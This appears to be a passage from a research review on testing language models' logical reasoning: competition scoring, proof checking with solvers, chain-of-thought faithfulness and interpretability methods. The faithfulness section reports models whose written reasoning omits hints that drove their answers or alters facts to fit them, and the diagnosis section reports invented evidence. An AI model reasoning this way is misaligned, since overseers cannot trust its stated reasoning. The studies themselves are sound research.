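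Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, entered a small fine-tuned model with an accuracy of 96.34% and an effect of 2.15. Its score was 96.34 ÷ (1 + ln 3.15), or 44.86. With the same accuracy and no measured effect, it would have scored 96.34. Four results from the 191-item English test show how much the score depends on which items a model gets wrong.

| Errors | Accuracy | Effect | Score |
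|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One | 99.48 | 1.06 | 57.68 |
| Four, one in each cell | 97.91 | 0.02 | 95.81 |
| Seven | 96.34 | 2.15 | 44.86 |

Each cell has 47 or 48 items, so one error lowers the accuracy in its cell by about 2.1 points. Because that cell is used in two of the four differences, the effect becomes about 1.06 and the score drops by more than 40 points. A system with four errors spread evenly across the cells scores far higher than a system with one error. When Li and colleagues had their own model correct the only error a stronger model had made, the score rose from 57.68 to 100.

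Chance alone therefore produces a measured effect in a system that has no bias. Kartáč and colleagues derive its approximate size for a system that has the same probability *a* of answering correctly in every cell, with *N* items per cell:

expected effect ≈ 200 √(*a*(1 − *a*) ÷ π*N*)

An unbiased system that is 98% accurate would have an expected effect of about 2.3 on this test and a score of about 45. At Li and colleagues' accuracy, the formula gives an expected effect of about 3.1. They measured a smaller effect, 2.15, so their result is not evidence of bias. In Kartáč and colleagues' simulations, only four submissions to the English part had a significantly larger effect than an unbiased system would have.

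The competition's measure of believability's effect can also be large when believability hardly changes accuracy. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) had language models translate syllogisms into formulas, then used the solver Z3 to check validity. This method correctly classified about 98% of the invalid arguments but only 52% of the valid ones. Believability changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points, but the competition's measure gave an effect of 26.28.

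The error came from the translation, not the solver. "There are no humans that are not made of glass" means that all humans are made of glass, but it was translated to mean that none are. Such a mistake usually makes a valid argument invalid and rarely makes an invalid one valid. Akinfaderin and Diallo got better results by taking a majority vote among five combinations of model and prompt, and using the solver only when the vote was three to two. The solver's answer replaced the majority's in 30 cases and was correct in 19 of them.

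### A perfect score from a lookup table

Several teams scored 100 on the English part. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, did so with a program that looked up each syllogism in a table of valid forms. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used the same approach and also scored 100 in twelve languages, after adding a step that translated the logical words into English.

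In their method, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, first rewrites the argument using letters for the terms and four standard sentence types. The argument about whales becomes "all A are B; all C are A; so all C are B". A program then records the type of each sentence and the position of the term that the premises share. Each of the three sentences can be any of the four types, and the terms can be arranged in four ways, which gives 4³ × 4 = 256 forms. Only 24 of them are valid, and nine of those are valid only if we assume that the classes have members. The whale argument has one of the 24 valid forms, but the rose argument, "all A are B; all C are B; so all C are A", does not.

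The program never receives the words "whale" or "rose", so believability can affect its verdict only by affecting the rewriting. This makes the lookup a good solution to the competition's problem, but the score of 100 is little evidence of whether Gemini can judge validity. It shows that the model can rewrite these sentences correctly and that the arguments belong to a small class whose valid forms logicians identified long ago. The same table would be useless for an argument that contains "if" or needs three premises.

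Whether reading an argument or judging it is harder depends on the model. Kartáč and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, on their validation items. It got 84.17% right when it judged the arguments itself, 95.83% when it translated them into formulas for a theorem prover to judge, and 79.22% when it judged the formulas itself. In English, Gemini 3 Flash got 98.43% right without a prover, which left little room for improvement. Its effect was 2.13, about what would be expected of an unbiased system with that accuracy. On arguments in twelve languages with irrelevant premises, its accuracy on validity was 86.98% and its effect was 7.29, compared with about 5.5 expected from chance alone.

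One of Gemini's supposed errors in English was accepting the argument "No bikes are cars; every bike is a vehicle; so some vehicles are bikes." Muhamad and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards believable conclusions. But if bikes exist, the second premise alone guarantees the conclusion. The competition's answers assume elsewhere that classes have members. Akinfaderin and Diallo found seven training examples that are valid only on this assumption, and all seven are labelled "valid".

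A similar argument about birds, which the organisers had also labelled "invalid", was accepted by the prover that Kartáč and colleagues built. They explain that the argument lacks the structure of a traditional syllogism because "birds" appears in all three sentences. The lookup program rejects such arguments for the same reason, so its answers match the organisers' labels. Gemini's answer was nevertheless right by the definition of validity, but the competition counted it both as an error and as evidence of a content effect.

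## Checking the steps a model writes down

When a model writes out its reasoning, a tester can check every step as well as the final answer. The tester can then find cases where the model used an invalid step to reach a conclusion that follows from the premises, which checking only the answer would miss.

Suppose a problem gives four premises and asks for a proof that the patient can go home:

- (P1) If the patient has an aneurysm, the scan shows bleeding or swelling.
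- (P2) The scan shows no bleeding.
- (P3) The scan shows no swelling.
- (P4) If the patient has no aneurysm, the patient can go home.

| Step | Valid proof | Faulty proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scan shows neither bleeding nor swelling (P2, P3) | The scan shows no bleeding (P2) |
| 2 | There is no aneurysm (P1, step 1) | There is no aneurysm (P1, step 1) |
| 3 | The patient can go home (P4, step 2) | The patient can go home (P4, step 2) |

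Both proofs reach the right conclusion, but step 2 of the faulty proof has a countermodel, a patient with an aneurysm whose scan shows swelling and no bleeding. P3 rules that patient out, but the faulty proof never uses P3. By the same reasoning, a patient who does have swelling would be sent home. Step 3 is valid in both proofs, since it follows from P4 and step 2. To find the fault, a checker therefore has to compare each step with the statements the step relies on.

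*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2023) introduced PrOntoQA, an early test of this kind. Its problems were simple enough for a program to convert each sentence a model wrote into logic. GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT mostly made valid individual steps, but when several valid steps were available, they often took one that led away from the conclusion and did not recover.

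### Checking proofs with a solver

*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies step-by-step checking to longer problems. Its program starts from a conclusion and works backwards, adding premises that imply it by basic patterns such as modus ponens and modus tollens. A language model then turns the formulas into a story. Each of the 900 problems has between 2 and 19 different proofs, averaging about six steps, and the tested models had to find as many as they could.

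A language model translates each step of a proof into a formula, and the theorem prover Prover9 tests whether the step follows from the premises it cites. Prover9 also tests whether the final conclusion follows from only the premises the proof uses. The faulty proof about the patient would fail both tests, because P1, P2 and P4 do not imply that the patient can go home.

In every problem, the conclusion follows from the full set of premises, so a test that scored only conclusions would accept every proof. The table shows the percentage of proofs the checker accepted.

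| Model | Problems with at least one valid proof | Proofs that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 21.6 | 9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 36.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning first | 61.7 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 61.0 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, reasoning first | 88.0 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.1 | 90.1 |

The most common faults were steps that did not follow from the cited premises and steps that cited only some of the premises they needed. One proof by a Qwen model used two premises: a research team did its fieldwork in spring or summer, and if it did the fieldwork in summer, it completed its study. The model concluded from these that the team completed its study, which does not follow if the fieldwork was in spring. The conclusion was right because other premises in the problem covered that case, but the proof did not use them.

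GPT-5.1 may reason invalidly less often than nine times out of ten, despite its low scores. Asking for as many proofs as possible encourages a model to pad its answer with bad ones, and the checker rejects a step that leaves out a necessary rule even if the rule is in the problem. Some failures may therefore be careless citation. A reader can't tell careless citation from invalid reasoning, because both leave a gap in the written proof.

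#### Language models as judges

Many researchers ask another language model to judge written reasoning, which avoids translating it into formulas for a solver. Wu and colleagues compared both methods with the verdicts of four graduate students who co-wrote the paper. The language models acting as judges received a correct proof for reference, but the solver-based checker did not.

| Checker | Agreement on steps (%) | Agreement on whole proofs (%) |
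|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 77.3 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge, reasoning first | 87.2 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 86.1 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as translator, with Prover9 | 98.8 | 95.2 |

The judges wrongly accepted some steps and wrongly rejected others. One proof inferred C from A and B without citing the rule "if A and B, then C". The judges accepted this step, apparently by supplying the missing rule themselves. Another proof validly inferred "not C" in a single step from "A or B", "if A then not C" and "if B then not C", but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, as judge, rejected it. The agreement rates do not show which mistake is more common. Wrongly accepting a step is worse for someone looking for invalid inferences, because the error then goes unreported.

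The solver's advantage may be smaller on ordinary text. The problems started out as formulas, so the researchers could show the translator which formulas matched particular sentences. Contracts and medical reports don't come with matching formulas. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with proofs in OWL, a formal language for describing categories. When its researchers stated the premises in English instead, they could no longer check the steps automatically.

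### Valid steps that the answer does not need

A solver will also accept valid steps that aren't needed for the answer. Suppose Ryan has five cats and four dogs, Eleanor has three more cats than Ryan, and Leo has two more dogs than Ryan. Finding how many cats Eleanor has takes one step, 5 + 3 = 8. A model that first calculates that Leo has six dogs makes no error, but it takes two steps instead of one.

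In *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?*, Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues (2025) measured this with the same kind of arithmetic problem. They generated each problem from a set of formal facts and rules so that a program could find the shortest proof. They then matched the sentences in a model's answer to the facts that can be derived from the problem, and counted those that the shortest proof did not need. Counting words would have worked less well, because a model can be wordy without making unnecessary inferences.

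When about half of the given facts were irrelevant, about half of the intermediate results that models derived were irrelevant too, even in problems they solved correctly. The models derived more irrelevant results when the irrelevant facts mentioned the same person or thing (such as Ryan or cats) as the question. Following shared words is often a sensible way to search for a proof, but it relies on subject matter rather than logical implication.

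The irrelevant facts also lowered accuracy, often even when there was only one. The models usually did better on problems of the same length without irrelevant facts, so length alone does not explain the drop. An irrelevant fact doesn't change what follows from the others, so adding one works like the rewordings in metamorphic tests.

A proof's length is a poor guide to its quality. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), most of the solved problems in one task had a proof of fewer than 30 lines, while Gemini 2.5 produced an incorrect proof of 2,045 lines. Correct proofs were shorter than average for most models but longer than average for some of the strongest, including GPT-5.2.

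### Reasoning failures in fault diagnosis

Real problems rarely come with a complete list of premises. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on the more realistic task of finding the cause of failures in cloud software. Such software consists of many connected services, so a fault in one can trigger alerts in others. The models received alerts recorded after deliberately caused faults in two systems. They had to name the three most likely faults and the path by which each could have spread.

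The models either received all the information at once or used software tools to look up connections between services. When using tools, they worked either one step at a time or from a plan. GPT-5 then searched 3,073 records of their reasoning for 16 types of failure. The table gives the percentage of records in which it found each of five types.

| Failure | All information at once | Tools, step by step | Tools, with a plan |
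|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence too weak for the claim | 85.3 | 85.1 | 69.8 |
| Unsupported claim about a cause | 83.9 | 72.5 | 60.2 |
| Invented evidence | 51.8 | 44.1 | 45.1 |
| Contradiction | 14.6 | 15.4 | 27.9 |
| Invalid inference pattern | 11.6 | 21.4 | 20.2 |

The last category includes formal fallacies, such as affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent, and informal ones, such as concluding from one error on one machine that a whole service is down. The rate of formal fallacies alone therefore can't be higher than these figures. Models much more often started from invented or inadequate evidence, which no test of validity would catch.

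Formal fallacies are also hard to identify in diagnosis. "If the memory is full, the service slows down; the service has slowed down; so the memory is full" affirms the consequent, but full memory may be the best available guess, and the task was to guess. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the records that GPT-5 had labelled and reported high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect). But at the rates in the table, 30 records would contain only about three to six invalid inferences, too few to show how reliably GPT-5 recognises them.

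The study gives clearer evidence of right answers with wrong explanations. When Qwen 3 4B worked step by step on one of the systems, its three guesses included the correct fault 29% of the time, compared with 6% for random guessing. But it gave a path that exists in the system only 2% of the time, so in at least 27% of cases it named the right fault without giving a real path for any of its guesses. The model had often not looked up the connections at all. An engineer who used its explanation to trace the fault would have searched in the wrong place.

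### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A valid proof supports its conclusion no matter how the model reached that conclusion. But researchers who want to learn which unwritten rule a model follows need to know whether the written steps helped produce the answer. Even when the model writes its reasoning before its answer, its activations may favour a particular answer before it starts writing.

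*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that influenced its answer. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to that answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably caused the change. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity did not cause the omissions.

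In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for following hints to wrong answers in six training settings. The model learned to follow the hint in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings its written reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. These experiments show that written reasoning can leave out a decisive influence, though the steps it includes may still have contributed to the answer. The models tested are also now old.

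In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then whether the second is south of the first. Some models tended to answer "yes" to both and wrote a plausible argument each time, sometimes changing the facts to suit the answer. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These results differ greatly from Anthropic's partly because the studies measured different things. A model can give consistent answers and still fail to mention what influenced them.

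Writing out the reasoning clearly matters in some tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash's large gain from written reasoning on Andrieu and Sileo's modal pairs would be hard to explain if it already had the answers before it began to write. But the benefit need not come from what the sentences mean. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small networks to produce a row of dots before answering. The networks then solved problems that they could not solve when answering immediately, so they must have used the extra positions for computation that the text did not show. This took special training, and ordinary models may not do it.

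Researchers can test a particular step by changing it and letting the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same however they change the step, the model did not depend on it. They can also change the problem, for example by altering P3 in the patient example so that the scan does show swelling. A model that really infers "no aneurysm" from "no bleeding" will still send the patient home, while one that used P3 without writing it down will not. Both models write the same faulty proof for the original problem, but only the first model's inference needs correcting.

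### Correcting answers with an outside checker

A checker can also catch errors before they reach the user. In the simplest arrangement, a language model translates the problem into logic and a solver decides what follows. *LINC* (2023) used this method with StarCoder+, a small open-weight model, and scored 10 percentage points higher on ProofWriter, a set of artificial problems, than GPT-4 did with written reasoning. On FOLIO, which human experts wrote, GPT-4 did about equally well with and without the solver. The solver is just as reliable on both sets, but FOLIO's more varied sentences are harder to translate.

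Other systems return errors to the language model and prompt it to try again. Logic-LM, also from 2023, sends back the solver's error messages when a formula does not run. A checker that examines individual steps can give more useful feedback. For the faulty proof about the patient, it could report that step 2 fails if the scan shows swelling, and the model could then repair the proof by adding P3.

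*SymStep* (2026) checks each step as the model produces it. In one of its puzzles, a model works out that Adam is the engineer, but its final answer lists Adam as the teacher. SymStep is designed to stop such errors by rejecting any statement that contradicts one it has already accepted. Consistency is a weaker requirement than validity. Early in the same puzzle, the clues rule out Adam as the doctor, but not Beth or Chris. "Chris is the doctor" is then consistent with everything established so far, but it doesn't follow, and a later clue shows that it is false.

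#### A valid proof of the wrong claim

These methods are as vulnerable to mistranslation as the solver-based systems at SemEval were. Suppose P2 and P3 are replaced with "the scan does not show both bleeding and swelling", and the language model mistranslates this as "the scan shows neither bleeding nor swelling". From P1 and the mistranslation, the solver correctly proves that there is no aneurysm and reports no error. But the original sentence allows a scan with swelling alone, and the conclusion does not follow from it. The user gets a wrong answer with a formally correct proof, which may be more convincing than a mistake the model made on its own.

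Some mistranslations can be detected automatically. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses puzzles from a law school admission test and requires the formulas to make exactly one answer option correct. A translation that makes no option or several options correct must contain a mistake, but one that makes only a wrong option correct would still pass. *Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning* (2024) also uses provers to look for translation errors, and reports substantially fewer of them. A person can catch the rest by comparing the formulas with the original sentences, but that is some of the work the system was meant to save.

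An outside checker corrects the answer without changing the model's weights. Its feedback is only added to the input, so the model may make the same invalid inference in the next conversation. To change the weights, developers would have to use the checker's verdicts in training, as *Rewarding Novel Deductions* does.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Mathematicians face the same translation problem, but they can limit how much needs human judgment. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a language model writes both a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows by fixed rules. People need to check that the theorem and its definitions match the intended mathematics, but they don't have to read the proof.

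The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much reading a machine check can spare people. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean, found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). No person could have read the proof in that time, but the claim takes only a sentence to state: apart from the known zeros at the negative even numbers, every zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part of one half.

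The certificate shows that the theorem follows from Lean's axioms. It would show this however the proof was produced, so it is little evidence of how the model reasons. Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge, who had guided the approach, as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The checked file doesn't record that division of labour or how many invalid steps Lean rejected along the way.

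Those rejected steps matter for judging the model. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a valid proof on each independent attempt, it has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts. The checker would discard the failures, leaving only a valid proof to publish. Luck could not produce millions of correct lines all at once, so the Riemann proof is strong evidence that Claude can help build very long valid arguments when a checker is available. It is much weaker evidence about how often Claude's inferences are valid when no checker rejects the bad ones.

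Lean also accepts proofs with unnecessary steps. A later version of the proof had 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

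## Locating inference inside the network

A model can give the right verdict, or write a valid proof, without using the rule that its output suggests. To find out what produced the verdict, researchers read the model's activations or change them. Reading an activation shows what information the network contains. Changing the activation and checking the answer gives stronger evidence, because it shows whether the network uses that information.

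The language models in these studies are transformers, the standard design. Each layer adds to the activation vector at every word position. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, while other units process each position separately.

### What probes can read

A probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether an argument is valid. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the activation by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold.

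Kean and Boix-Adsera trained linear probes on the four conditional patterns in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B (36 layers) and Gemma-4-12B (48 layers). The probes predicted the two features of the second premise that distinguish the patterns, and whether the argument is valid. Probe accuracy rose through the middle layers and was nearly perfect by layer 21 in Qwen and layer 24 in Gemma.

A linear probe could not have worked out validity from those two features by itself. Let *x* be 1 if the second premise concerns the antecedent and 0 if it concerns the consequent, and let *y* be 1 if it affirms and 0 if it denies. Any linear score *s*(*x*, *y*) = *ax* + *by* + *c* satisfies

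*s*(1, 1) + *s*(0, 0) = *s*(1, 0) + *s*(0, 1)

The left side adds the scores of the two valid patterns, and the right side adds those of the two invalid ones. If both valid patterns scored above the threshold and both invalid ones below it, the two sums could not be equal. The probe's success therefore suggests that earlier layers had already combined the two features.

A probe can also succeed without detecting reasoning. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B's activations to identify whether the model was reading a problem that called for deduction, induction (generalising from cases) or abduction (finding the best explanation). The probes were 100% accurate, but each kind of problem came from a different dataset with its own format. When the researchers removed everything in the activations that a linear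 formula could predict from the question's source, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to chance.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probes had detected only format. That conclusion is too strong, because the source and the kind of reasoning coincide exactly in their data, so removing one removes the other whether or not the model represents kinds of reasoning. The experiment does show that the probes' original 100% accuracy was not evidence of such a representation. Kean and Boix-Adsera avoid this problem by using the same templates and vocabulary for valid and invalid arguments.

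Even a well-controlled probe may detect something the network doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared networks whose training task required a grammatical property, such as tense, with networks whose task did not. Probes detected the property about equally well in both. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studied a small puzzle-solving network that is not a language model. Probes detected facts about the puzzle, such as whether a Sudoku row broke the rules, with about 90% accuracy. But removing the directions the probes relied on did no more damage than removing random directions.

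A failed probe doesn't prove that information is absent. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment with 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, adding a vector to the activations steered the output, even though three methods of reading the activations had failed to find the answer.

### Why readable information may go unused

Sometimes the information reaches the output, but a bias towards one answer hides it. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, and the other half had one altered detail. The model, which had also accepted nearly everything in Hasan and colleagues' test, answered "yes" every time. Yet a linear probe, tested only on proof structures it had not seen in training, scored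 valid conclusions above invalid ones in about 96% of comparisons. A method based on shared words reached 76%, so wording explains only part of the result.

A model's next-word probabilities come from a score for each word. Villuri and colleagues looked at the difference between two of these scores:

margin = score for "yes" − score for "no"

The model answers "yes" if the margin is positive. A valid conclusion had a higher margin than an invalid one about 89% of the time, so most of the information about validity had reached the output. But the margins were all positive, so the model always answered "yes". Choosing a different threshold, without changing anything inside the network, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four solved examples to the prompt raised it to 82%, mostly by shifting the margins in the same way.

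This comparison helps with diagnosis. If the margin separates valid from invalid arguments, a tester can correct the bias from outside the network. If only a probe separates them, the network contains the information but does not use it to answer. If neither does, the network may not contain the information at all. Villuri and colleagues found an example of this last case in a task about an ant moving around a grid. On long paths, the margin ranked a true final position above a false one 54% of the time and a probe did so 58% of the time, both close to guessing.

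A model can also give a competing answer while the right one is still readable in its activations. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) assigned one word to a first label and another to a second, with filler text after each, and asked for the first word. When Qwen2.5-3B gave a wrong word from the list of candidates, a probe could often still recover the right one from the model's last layer (74% of the time in one setting, against 2% by chance). With filler passages of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments), the model got none of 400 items right, but it got 399 right when the researchers repeated the correct assignment near the question. In a long argument, a premise could likewise remain readable in the activations without affecting the conclusion.

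### Patching, ablation and sufficiency

Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the answer. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, then copy an activation from the first run into the second. Suppose both prompts begin "If Mary was at the wedding, Sue was at the wedding". The first, called the clean prompt, continues "Sue was not there, so Mary was not there". The second, called the corrupted prompt, continues "Mary was not there, so Sue was not there". If copying the output of one attention head moves the verdict on the second argument from "invalid" towards "valid", that head carries information that affects the verdict.

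Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, measure the effect as

sufficiency = (patched margin − corrupted margin) ÷ (clean margin − corrupted margin)

The margin here is the score of the answer to the clean prompt minus the score of the answer to the corrupted one. If the margin is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt and 0 after patching, the patch has restored half of the difference.

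Nguyen and colleagues studied models that write out deductions step by step. At each step, the model chooses a premise, decides whether to add another, and chooses a rule. For each decision, patching about 3% of the attention heads (30 of 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B) restored most of the difference, and nearly all of it for choosing premises and rules.

Patching can detect only information that differs between the two prompts. Both wedding prompts contain the same conditional, so patching a head that reads the conditional might have no effect even though the inference depends on that head.

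Ablation tests whether a model's performance depends on a component by setting the component's output to zero or replacing it with an average. The result can be misleading because other heads may compensate, which makes an important component look dispensable. Ablation can also put the network into a state that never normally occurs, which can lower performance even if the component had no special role in the task. Researchers therefore compare the drop in performance with the drop from ablating random components.

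When Nguyen and colleagues ablated the heads they had identified, about 3% of the total, the share of correct steps fell almost to zero. The models still wrote in the right format, but without meaningful reasoning. Their scores on a general-knowledge test also fell, though by less, so these heads are not used only for deduction. Ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers did much less harm.

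The strictest of these tests keeps only the suspected circuit and ablates everything else. If the model still performs the task, the circuit is sufficient for it, though other circuits may be too. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows this with models trained to predict steps of Lean proofs, where even the rule for breaking ties between equally scored heads changed which heads were selected.

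### A circuit for completing syllogisms

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, used patching and ablation to trace a syllogism through GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 384 attention heads. The model had to complete arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". It succeeded if it gave C a higher probability than B. The researchers describe four stages:

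1. Early heads look back to the previous "A are" and raise the score of the letter that followed it. This favours B, the wrong answer.
2. Other heads match the second B with the first, and information about the repeated letter collects at the position of C.
3. At that position, one head in layer 11 lowers the score of B.
4. Later heads carry information about the letters to the end of the text, where the prediction shifts from B to C.

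To find the third stage, Kim and colleagues broke the link between the premises by replacing the second B with a new letter, as in "All A are B. All D are C". Restoring the layer-11 head's original output moved the prediction back towards C. Performance fell when they ablated the whole circuit, and recovered fully when they kept only the circuit's heads. The circuit also worked when they replaced the letters with numbers, or wrote "each A is" instead of "all A are".

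#### Where world knowledge comes in

The circuit was still necessary when ordinary words replaced the letters. Keeping only the circuit preserved much of the model's performance on arguments with true premises, such as "all men are humans; all humans are mortal; so all men are mortal". It was not enough for arguments with false premises, such as "all pilots are people; all people are blond; so all pilots are blond". Other heads must therefore contribute to the answers on those arguments.

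Kim and colleagues also changed the subject of the argument, for example by replacing "men" with another word. In this form of syllogism, the subject should not affect whether the model prefers "mortal" to "humans". With letters, changing it made no difference on average (0.00). With words, it lowered the margin by an average of 0.66, although the effect varied widely between items. They attribute this to additional heads that encode world knowledge, but the evidence for such heads is indirect because they did not establish what each head does.

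#### Forms that the circuit does not explain

The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four valid forms on which GPT-2 Medium was at least 60% accurate, but for only one of the other eleven. On "no A are B; all C are B; so no A are C", the model was 4% accurate and the circuit was neither necessary nor sufficient. The study therefore explains some of the model's successes but not its worst failures.

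It is also unclear whether the circuit tracks validity. The model did best (84%) on "some B are A; all B are C; so some A are C". Changing each "some" to "all" gives an invalid argument with the letters in the same places, as in "all cats are animals; all cats are mammals; so all animals are mammals". Kim and colleagues describe a mechanism that depends on which letter occurs twice and does not distinguish "some" from "all", so it might complete both arguments with C. They tested only valid forms, and their completion task gives the model no way to answer that no conclusion follows.

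The researchers describe the circuit as error correction, unlike the abstract rules a human expert would apply. They found compatible patterns in Llama 3.2 1B and two Pythia models. Two Qwen2.5 models also suppressed the repeated term, but at the end of the text.

### Validity and plausibility as directions

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the source of the content effect in the activations of ten larger models, at the last position before the answer. For each layer, they computed two vectors:

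*v*(validity) = mean activation when the model answers "valid" − mean activation when it answers "invalid"

*v*(plausibility) = mean activation when the model answers "true" − mean activation when it answers "false"

The second vector comes from a separate task, in which the models judged single statements such as "All evergreens are pines". Both vectors use each model's answers, right or wrong, because the researchers wanted to capture the model's own judgments.

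They then steered the model with each vector, adding it to the activations when the model would have answered "invalid" or "false" and subtracting it otherwise. This reversed nearly every answer on the vector's own task when applied in late layers, but had almost no effect in early layers.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors *u* and *v* align:

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* ÷ (|*u*| |*v*|)

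Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the layers where steering worked well, the similarity between the validity and plausibility vectors was 0.48 to 0.64 for Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. As controls, the researchers made vectors for whether a request is harmless and for whether one term is broader than another. Their similarity to the validity vector was between −0.17 and 0.13, so the alignment between validity and plausibility does not come only from using two-way questions or the same vocabulary.

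However, part of it may result from using the model's own answers. When Qwen2.5-32B answers directly, about two-thirds of the arguments it calls valid have believable conclusions, compared with fewer than two-fifths of those it calls invalid. Subtracting the two averages could therefore leave some information about plausibility in the validity vector. A model with a larger content effect would have more of this information in its vector, which could contribute to a correlation between similarity and bias.

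#### Similarity and the size of the bias

Bertolazzi and colleagues found such a correlation across 57 combinations of model and prompt. Leaving out a small adjustment for each model, their regression is

content effect = −0.260 + 0.557 × similarity + 0.188 (for direct answers only)

The coefficient for similarity is statistically significant (*p* = 0.017), but its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.10 to 1.01. At a similarity of 0.6, the equation predicts a content effect of 0.26 for direct answers and 0.07 with written reasoning. Lowering the similarity by about 0.34 would reduce the predicted effect by the same amount as switching to written reasoning.

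In nine of the ten models, adding or subtracting the plausibility vector in some late layers also reversed most validity judgments, and doing the same with the validity vector reversed most truth judgments. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-4B. Plausibility information can therefore change validity judgments. The experiment doesn't show how much of the ordinary content effect arises this way, because the researchers chose whether to add or subtract each vector in order to reverse the answer.

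Written reasoning greatly reduced the content effect, but the similarity between the vectors did not change significantly (*p* = 0.625). Alignment alone therefore cannot produce a large bias. The researchers' plots of Qwen2.5-32B's activations suggest a possible explanation. When the model answered directly, many activations lay close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid", where a small shift from plausibility could change the verdict. When it wrote out its reasoning, the activations formed tighter groups farther from the boundary, so plausibility could shift them in the same direction as before without changing the answer.

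Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the two vectors align because models see few valid arguments with false premises in training, but they did not test this.

### A small subspace for conditional arguments

Kean and Boix-Adsera make the bolder claim that their results suggest a localizable "core machinery for logic". Their method searches for what they call a minimal viable subspace, the smallest part of a layer's activations that is enough for a task.

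An activation in Qwen3-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A subspace of rank 1 is a line through this space, and one of rank 2 is a plane. The method replaces each activation *h*, at every word position, with its projection:

*h* ↦ *μ* + *UU*ᵀ(*h* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average activation over unrelated text, and the columns of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors, one for each dimension of the subspace. *U*ᵀ(*h* − *μ*) measures how far the activation lies from the average along each of these directions, and multiplying by *U* turns the measurements back into a full vector. This discards every other difference between *h* and the average. Training adjusts *U* to make the altered model's answers match the original model's as closely as possible. To remove the subspace instead, the researchers replace *UU*ᵀ with *I* − *UU*ᵀ, where *I* is the identity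 matrix.

The researchers built 10,720 arguments from the four conditional patterns, each with an affirmative or a negated consequent. Besides "if", the rules used wording such as "whenever", "all trains are clean" and "the set of trains is a subset of the set of bolts". They tested the subspaces on new subject matter, on three kinds of wording left out of training, and on nonsense words.

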